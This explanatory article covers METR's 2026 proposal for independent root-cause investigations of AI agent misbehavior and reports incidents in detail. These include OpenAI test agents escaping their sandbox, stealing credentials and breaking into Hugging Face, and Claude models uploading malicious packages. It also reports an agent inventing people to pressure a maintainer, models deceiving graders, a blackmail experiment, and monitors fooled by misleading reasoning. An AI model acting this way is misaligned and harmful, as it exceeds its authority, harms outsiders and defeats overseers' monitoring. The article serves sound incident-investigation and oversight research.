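# METR's call for independent root-cause investigations of AI agent misbehavior

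## AI agents, METR and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. On July 28, 2026, it proposed that AI companies systematically track misalignment incidents, in which an AI agent knowingly acts against what its developer or user intended. It also asked them to let outside researchers lead or review deep investigations of the worst incidents. These investigations look for a root cause, meaning the feature of training or deployment without which the misbehavior would not have occurred or would have been much rarer.

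The proposal came a week after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that agents in their own tests had taken unauthorized action against outsiders.

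### Agents, transcripts and training

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent issues a command, reads the result and picks its next command, and it may continue for hours with nobody watching. Because an agent can do damage along the way, developers usually test it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems. Complete isolation is often impractical. An agent that writes software, for example, needs ready-made software packages, and OpenAI supplied them through an internal service that fetched them from the internet for the agents.

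Every run of an agent leaves a transcript, which records the agent's actions, their results and, where available, its chain of thought. The chain of thought is text that a model writes before it acts or answers. It is important for explaining an incident, because the same command can follow from a misunderstanding or from a decision to break a rule. The organization that runs the agent holds the transcript, while the owner of a computer that the agent attacks has only traces of the commands that arrived.

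Developers shape an agent's habits largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to a high score more likely. Because a grader can score only what it can check, a model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task as its designers meant, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI gave an example in its August 26 technical report on the attack. One agent in training had to recreate software that it could query but not open. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, so the training strengthened behavior that OpenAI did not want.

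Researchers also distinguish a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its propensity, what it tends to try to do. ExploitGym, the test at the center of the July attack, measures capability. It uses 898 cybersecurity tasks to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see the most its models could do. Afterwards, the company built a second test to measure propensity, specifically how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than one percent of the baseline when OpenAI ran the model with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, instead of the sparse instructions it gives research models. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain a drop that large. A capability score is therefore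 not enough to predict how a model will behave, and a propensity measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### METR before the attack

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and became independent in late 2023. For most of its history it measured AI capabilities. METR says it has more recently also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

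METR is funded mainly by donations, including from the Audacious Project, a funding program housed at TED, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free access to their models, which it describes as "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter and bill model use). It also depends on the companies' cooperation, because nobody can study an unreleased model without its developer's consent. METR does accept government funding, including from AISI, which had an incident of its own to report in the summer of 2026.

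In 2024 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, published a clarification that the group had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight of AI companies. By 2026, however, METR was listing incident investigations as part of its work with developers.

METR's most extensive look inside AI companies before the attack was its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models in-house. The companies also described their monitoring systems and the incidents they had seen. Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company for weeks, with access to its internal systems. METR wanted to know what the companies' internal agents could do, whether they would attempt something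 harmful, and whether the attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

To answer the second of these questions, METR collected 44 documented incidents and scored each for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measured how far the agent had knowingly exceeded the limits its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness measured what the agent had done to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. The incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The collection cannot show how often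 agents misbehave, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to report.

METR concluded overall that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own while no person knows about it or has allowed it, and that they plausibly had a reason to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

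One reason for reassurance was that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard things, so a monitor that read this chain of thought would probably catch a plot. The researcher inside Anthropic had tested this by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt would have caught it almost immediately.

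### The attack, day by day

OpenAI had warnings well before July. In May its agents, during training, began leaving notes for one another in the package service, a product called Artifactory made by the company JFrog, and by May 26 some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. What followed, in the dates that OpenAI later published, was this:

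- **July 4 to 7.** Heavy agent activity knocked the package service offline late on July 4. The next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with new restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 8.** Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service and began looking on Hugging Face for material related to their tests.
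- **July 9 and 10.** Agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They also found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents.
- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one of these to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories, some internal data and a large number of credentials.
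- **July 16.** Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent system had attacked it.
- **July 17.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19.** A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside the company's own research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test.
- **July 20.** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies compared notes and realized that they were probably investigating the same event.
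- **July 21.** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Two models took part in the attack. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, carried out most of it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to the public, carried out some of it. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be solving separate test problems joined in and coordinated through their improvised message board.

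Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions. Most led nowhere, but enough worked to give the agents a way into Hugging Face's systems. An engineer at Hugging Face who helped reconstruct the attack told her that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site.

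OpenAI said in late July that its models had also broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. Early coverage named Modal as another victim, but the weak point was in a customer's program, and Hugging Face and OpenAI both later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. OpenAI reported no other intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI thus learned what its agents had done about a week after they had stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faulted the company's monitoring, which had failed to alert the researchers running the test. The July 19 alert went off because agents in later runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face only when they investigated those attacks. Without them, OpenAI might have continued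 to see itself as a concerned customer. The company conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR's judgment from May holds up reasonably well against these events. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, but for days they acted in ways that nobody at the company had authorized or knew about. Once responders started looking, they found the connection to Hugging Face in about a day. METR's reassurance from the chain of thought looks weaker. Legible reasoning helps only if a person or program reads it in time, and OpenAI found in later reviews that its models had been highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated grader.

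### Anthropic, Meta and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, that Claude had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, it did have access, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

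The three incidents involved different models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early in the run that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was fake. The third, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's conduct match what people intend. That interpretation fits the research model's case best and Opus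 4.7's worst. Anthropic cautioned against concluding much from the three cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

Meta disclosed the next case on August 5. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. In a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that its model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had. Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by its evaluation partner.

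Unlike in the other cases, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, to see what a capable attacker could do with the same tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. It is unclear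 what the agent believed about its situation, and a faulty task description may have contributed.

AISI's security staff caught the activity on the morning of July 28, the day METR published its proposal, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They shut everything down within about an hour. However, the activity had begun three days earlier, and the monitoring that caught it was general-purpose. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1, it announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and said it could resume most of its evaluation work. Both AISI and Anthropic said after their incidents that they were discussing an independent review with METR.

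### How the public found out

No outside body told the public whose model was responsible in any of these cases. Hugging Face came closest. It detected the intrusion itself, announced it before OpenAI had connected the event to its own tests, and used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Yet *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted one that was free to download. It did not mention that the attack might have come from a company's test that had escaped control. Hugging Face's log showed what the agents had done on its machines, but OpenAI held the transcripts that recorded why they had done it and for whom.

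*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an opinion piece in favor of licensed outside verifiers, concludes that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly overstated for OpenAI. When OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face said that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation, and it had already gone to law enforcement. Somebody might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without an admission.

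The argument is much stronger in Anthropic's case. The first two affected organizations it was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had also missed them, in one case since April, until a competitor's incident prompted it to look.

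## What METR proposed on July 28, 2026

METR published its proposal as "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents". According to METR's summary, the post outlines the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access this might require, and how investigators should share their findings. The Decoder's August article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, covered the questions and the access in detail. By then OpenAI had announced that METR would assess how OpenAI's models had behaved during the attack, so the standard METR described would apply to its own upcoming work.

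METR wanted to know why the agents had misbehaved, whereas an ordinary security investigation establishes how an intruder got in, what it took and how to keep it out. According to The Decoder, the central questions are what underlying "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. A motive here is whatever aim best explains and predicts what an agent does, and the word need not imply that the agent has feelings.

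### Two steps and a missing threshold

The first step is for AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically. The second is a deep investigation of the most serious ones. Independent researchers would ideally lead this investigation, or at least review it in depth.

Whoever leads an investigation chooses which transcripts to open and which experiments to run, whereas a reviewer mostly judges evidence that the company has already selected. That evidence is sometimes very limited. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

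The Decoder gives no threshold for "most serious" and does not say who would apply one. This matters because severity can reasonably be judged by damage or by conduct, with different results. The Hugging Face attack did far more damage than AISI's incident, which harmed nobody, but the conduct in AISI's incident looks about as bad because the agent invented people to wear down a maintainer. METR's existing scores for overreach and deceptiveness measure conduct and could be a starting point. But if the company alone sets the threshold, it can keep an embarrassing case from outsiders by rating it as minor.

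Even keeping the log requires deciding what belongs in it, and often nobody can tell before investigating whether an agent acted knowingly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned. Researchers who have investigated worrying behavior have mostly arrived at benign explanations. A usable log would therefore have to include suspected cases and let investigators reclassify them later.

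### Questions about what the agents did

METR's first group of questions concerns the scope and character of the misbehavior. Three of them are factual: which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Other people can use the answers to judge how worried to be. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, so the problem was not confined to a model unavailable outside the company. Conditions matter because a model's propensity to misbehave can change greatly with the setting, as OpenAI's tests with Codex had shown. Safeguards matter because an agent that defeats a working filter is more alarming than one whose filter someone had switched off, as AISI had done.

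The next question is how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. A single passage from a chain of thought can be very misleading. Someone who read only Claude Mythos 5's early objection to uploading its malicious package would expect it to stop, while its later conclusion that the internet was fake, read alone, might look like an honest mistake. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the pattern "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

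METR also wanted to know whether the agent actively tried to deceive people. A model that tries to trick an automated grader, as OpenAI's did, may not lie to an engineer, so an investigator has to look separately for lies to staff, false reports and erased evidence.

The question about collusion concerns different instances of a model, which are copies that run separately, each with its own task. The agents that shared credentials in the July attack might have been following a common plan, or each might have used whatever the others left behind. The difference matters because a monitor that reads one transcript at a time could miss a plan spread across hundreds of them.

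The last and hardest question in the group is whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. A transcript can't settle this because it covers only the circumstances that occurred. The agents inside Hugging Face's cloud systems only simulated destructive commands, which suggests some restraint, but they might have run real ones if their task had required it. To find out, investigators have to put the same model in altered situations and watch what it does.

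### Questions about causes

The first question in METR's second group is whether investigators can trace the misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. OpenAI's example of the agent that earned its reward by copying software shows what a positive answer might look like. However, the misbehavior may not come from a single run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's best guess was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators who look for a single cause could miss a combination like that.

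Another question is whether the behavior emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. If it grew gradually, the developer could have noticed it in earlier versions and can watch for it in the next model. If it emerged suddenly, clean results from earlier versions would be much less reassuring. The timing also affects when outsiders should test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers with continuing, employee-like access.

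Finally, METR asked whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. In the July attack, for example, agents were back on the public internet through OpenAI's rebuilt package service a day after testing resumed. The repair had closed one route but had not made the agents less inclined to look for another. After its own incident, AISI (2026) first improved its sandboxing and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It separately investigated how alignment failures had contributed.

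### The access that METR asked for

The Decoder lists five kinds of access. Each serves some of the questions better than others:

| Access | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Does the behavior recur in similar situations? Would the agent do worse? Does a planned fix work? |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | Which models took part, and under what conditions? How did their reasoning develop? Did they deceive or collude? |
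| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active? Did the behavior surprise the developers? What do they plan to change? |
| Classifiers run over the training data | How often did similar incidents occur in training, and in which runs? |
| Ablations | Did a particular part of the training produce the behavior? |

A classifier here is an AI model that sorts text by following written instructions, for example flagging every training run in which an agent left its sandbox. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of the training and measures how behavior changes. METR treated ablations as helpful for an even more thorough investigation, which is understandable because they can require a company to retrain a model. But ablations come closest to testing whether something is a root cause. A classifier can show that similar behavior was common in training, but the attack might have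 happened even if that behavior had been absent.

The other items cannot replace one another either. Investigators need the transcripts to learn what happened in July, and they need the model to test what the agent would have done in other circumstances, because without it they can only guess. They also have to ask the staff on call on June 27 why they advised that there was no need to stop the test, since neither the transcripts nor the model will contain the reason.

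### How long it would take

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggested that narrower initial inquiries could give the public and other parties basic facts sooner.

The events of July support the case for speed. Once Anthropic heard that agents had escaped a cybersecurity test, it knew enough to search its own records without needing the root cause of OpenAI's problem. Early accounts do contain errors. The first coverage of the attack, for example, wrongly counted Modal among the victims. A quick inquiry therefore has to leave room for correction.

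Later investigations are roughly consistent with METR's estimate. AISI published its incident report in August and its analysis of the alignment failures on October 23, about twelve weeks after it discovered the activity. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an inquiry into Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks at first, and the two can extend it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, covers an investigation of the narrow kind, which took six days of work at OpenAI's premises.

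### Who decides what the public learns

METR's post also covered how to share the findings, but The Decoder mentions only the early release of basic facts. METR's practice before and after the post gives a fair idea of the arrangements it accepts.

For the Frontier Risk Report in the spring, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but had no editorial control. METR's reports now include a "redaction summary statement" on whether the company removed anything that mattered. In its August report on OpenAI, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The blog beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reposts the opening of that report, including the statement.

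In October Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed less favorable terms for their review: Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made only minor changes, which did not alter any conclusions. METR expected different terms in future.

Such statements are useful because they tell readers that a company had the power to cut something and whether it used that power. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. A veto is a bigger problem than a redaction, because when a company blocks a review, the statement that would have disclosed the veto isn't published either. The fact that Anthropic cut nothing from a published review is therefore weaker evidence of openness than it seems.

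### An earlier framework for agent incidents

Eleven months before METR's post, Ezell and colleagues, at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already worked out what the investigator of an agent incident would need. They borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treated an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They sorted the causes into three categories:

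- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. They come last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor give rise to them.

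Anthropic's incidents show how the categories fit together. The internet connection left open by mistake and the instruction saying there was none were both contextual factors. Claude made an error of understanding when it took real companies for simulated ones. Whatever in its training inclined it to explain away the evidence that they were real was a system factor. Each category calls for a different fix, and the firm that ran the test environment could fix only the contextual factors.

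The 2025 framework covers more kinds of event than METR's proposal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, damage or a violation of rights, and the framework uses this definition. It also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its main case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. METR's definition would include such a case only if the assistant knew that it was acting against its user's wishes. But METR goes further into motive, with a question about the agent's willingness to do worse that has no close counterpart in the framework.

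Both schemes largely leave out the company's own decisions. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for organizational influences and unsafe supervision. Neither their three categories nor the METR questions reported by The Decoder include such a level. An investigator could follow either list exactly and explain the agents' behavior thoroughly without asking why OpenAI's early warnings had no effect.

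The paper is more practical than METR's list about records. It separates what a company should put in every incident report from what it should keep and show to investigators on request. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, and a description of the agent's tools. The company would keep much more:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of scaffolding, with the model's reasoning and the time of each step;
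- a change log for every new version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding;
- for each tool, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and how the agent had gained access.

The paper's examples of the last item are credentials from the user or the developer and an account the agent created for itself.

Without such an archive, most of the access METR asked for would be worthless. Ezell and colleagues recommended that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They noted that Anthropic at the time kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If Anthropic had kept test transcripts for only that long, it would have missed at least one of the incidents it found in July, because the earliest dated from April. Ezell and colleagues also asked companies to let investigators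 rerun a serious incident with the same version of the model, which means someone has to keep that version in working order.

### Would the volume overwhelm investigators?

One objection to tracking every incident is that there are too many. *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds*, AInauten's summary of a news report, reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports that users post on X. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page notes that such partial reporting suggests the true total is higher. The increase is harder to interpret because the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face may have prompted more people to post.

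METR's two steps are a reasonable answer for the log, because an entry takes little work and most entries would not reach the second step. Anthropic needed only about a day to search its past test runs and find the ones in which Claude had acted against outsiders. But that search had a clear target, and a search for subtle dishonesty toward users would produce many more doubtful cases.

The objection applies more strongly to the deep investigations. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes the scale of the July attack from METR's August report. About 1,200 agents found the message board, 700 of them joined the attack, and in less than a week the agents produced more than 70,000 messages and files. That whole incident would be one line in a company's log. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate it, concluded that nobody yet has good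 approaches for understanding or overseeing the activities and aims of AI swarms. More money would help somewhat, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, partly to investigate incidents. But if the methods are missing, the threshold for a deep investigation has to be high enough that the few people able to do one can finish it.

### Would deep access expose trade secrets?

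The access list includes unreleased models, their unedited reasoning, and the data and methods used to train them, which are among the things AI companies guard most closely. A company could reasonably worry that a careless investigator might leak this material or that someone might steal it by breaking into the investigator's systems.

The second worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed on August 31 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but considered both episodes near-misses and increased its spending on security.

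Still, four companies have already given METR access to their internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That is a precedent for the first two items on the list, but a weaker one for searches of training data and for ablations, which could reveal how a company builds its models.

Working on the company's premises reduces the risk for those items too. A classifier can run on the company's own computers and give the investigators only counts and selected examples, so the training data never has to leave the building. Ezell and colleagues had recommended secure programs of this kind, either on site or through a restricted connection to the model. However, the company then controls the investigators' working conditions, including how long they stay and which tools they may use.

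Secrecy also makes the results harder to check, because other researchers cannot test a small group's conclusions if only that group may see the full evidence. Ezell and colleagues found no adequate way to turn such private analyses into public accountability. They suggested releasing part of the incident data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies.

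## How a root cause can be established

A transcript shows what an agent did, but investigators usually need experiments to find out why, because the same action can have very different causes. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Suppose an agent deletes the code that a company uses to monitor it. If the agent was clumsily trying to speed up a slow program, requiring a person's approval before any deletion may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around that requirement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a similar example to introduce model forensics, the investigation of why a model acted as it did.

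### Why a harmful action does not show a harmful motive

Like METR, the post counts an action as misaligned only if the AI system knew the action went against what the user intended. If the system causes harm without realizing it, the post counts that as a mistake instead.

One of the post's ten examples of worrying behavior with a benign explanation involves DeepSeek R1, which seemed to be failing a math test on purpose. It had often interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to do badly. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction for the model to consider how the situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

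The list is a good reason to investigate alarming behavior before warning about it. It is weaker evidence that such behavior is usually harmless, because the researchers chose the cases and some of the explanations are only partly benign. For example, a model that blackmails people in 18% of runs still has a problem. The post also attributes Claude Mythos Preview's aggressive shortcuts to overzealousness in finishing the user's task, but Anthropic later cited reckless actions by the same model as an earlier, milder form of the misalignment behind its 2026 incidents.

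### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

At least five explanations are plausible for the incidents of 2026. Each predicts something different about what the agent would do in other circumstances:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The agent was confused about its setting | It stops once it learns that the target is real or off limits |
| The task was broken | It behaves well when the task has a proper solution or when it can give up |
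| It imitated other agents | It behaves well when it cannot see what the others did |
| Training had taught it to game scores | It takes similar shortcuts in unrelated tasks, mainly where they would raise its score |
| It had a lasting goal of its own | It pursues the same end across different tasks, even at the expense of its score, and probably hides this |

An incident can have several root causes at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, added a fourth incident to the three that the company had disclosed in July. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. It then broke into a stranger's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It also tried to give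 up seven more times. The broken task and the model's confusion both contributed to the incident.

Imitation is hard to rule out as a cause of the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents read the same message board. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack, with a message board where a model could find other agents' notes on how to carry it out. None of the eight production models it tested attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game scores attacked in 38% of runs. Access to the notes was therefore not enough to make the production models attack, but training a model to game scores made a large difference. The simulation does not establish that OpenAI's agents had the same habit for the same reason.

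A lasting goal is the most worrying explanation and has the least support in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic found no sign that Claude pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or hid evidence.

The model forensics researchers studied a smaller case in which such predictions were easy to test. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a file. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the file. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

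If Kimi was avoiding work, fewer errors should have meant fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also let Kimi choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its work. A model trying to hide a shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi did not.

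They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that Kimi might have recognized the test or failed to understand the choice of review. Another difficulty is that Kimi could say what the right course was but still did something else, which comes close to the post's own definition of misalignment. The last test bears on concealment, but a model can knowingly disobey without trying to hide it.

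### Reading the transcript

Every investigation starts with the transcript, because it suggests which explanations to test, but it shouldn't end there. Anthropic, for example, relied on Claude's chain of thought when it said in July that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

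In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labeled only 1% that way during the incident. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the copies weren't given those instructions. But the model also treated signs of reality as further proof of an elaborate simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

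Questioning the model is of limited help in establishing a root cause. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and inserted a question about real-world harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it did admit a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 75% of replies that it had permission to enter a real company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Pointed questions can bring out knowledge that a model had ignored, but they can also suggest the answer.

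Anthropic also compared the model's words with its internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. However, the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.

A misleading chain of thought can persuade automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could see only the actions. This complicates METR's earlier reassurance that a monitor reading the chain of thought would probably catch a plot.

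### Rerunning the model with one thing changed

In a rerun, investigators cut the transcript at an important moment, change one feature of the situation and let the model continue many times. If the harmful action becomes much rarer, the feature they changed probably affects it. In longer reruns, another AI model usually simulates the results of the agent's commands, so nothing reaches the real internet.

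The clearest example concerns Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic tested separately whether the model was confused about the company being real or about having permission. In unmodified reruns, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was still 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's error was therefore mainly about permission, and the remedy is to make it check whether it has permission.

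Mythos 5 responded differently. Just before it committed to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But it still took the harmful path in about 45% of reruns, the same rate as without the evidence. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Simple confusion cannot explain this, because correcting the confusion should have changed the behavior well before such an explicit statement was needed.

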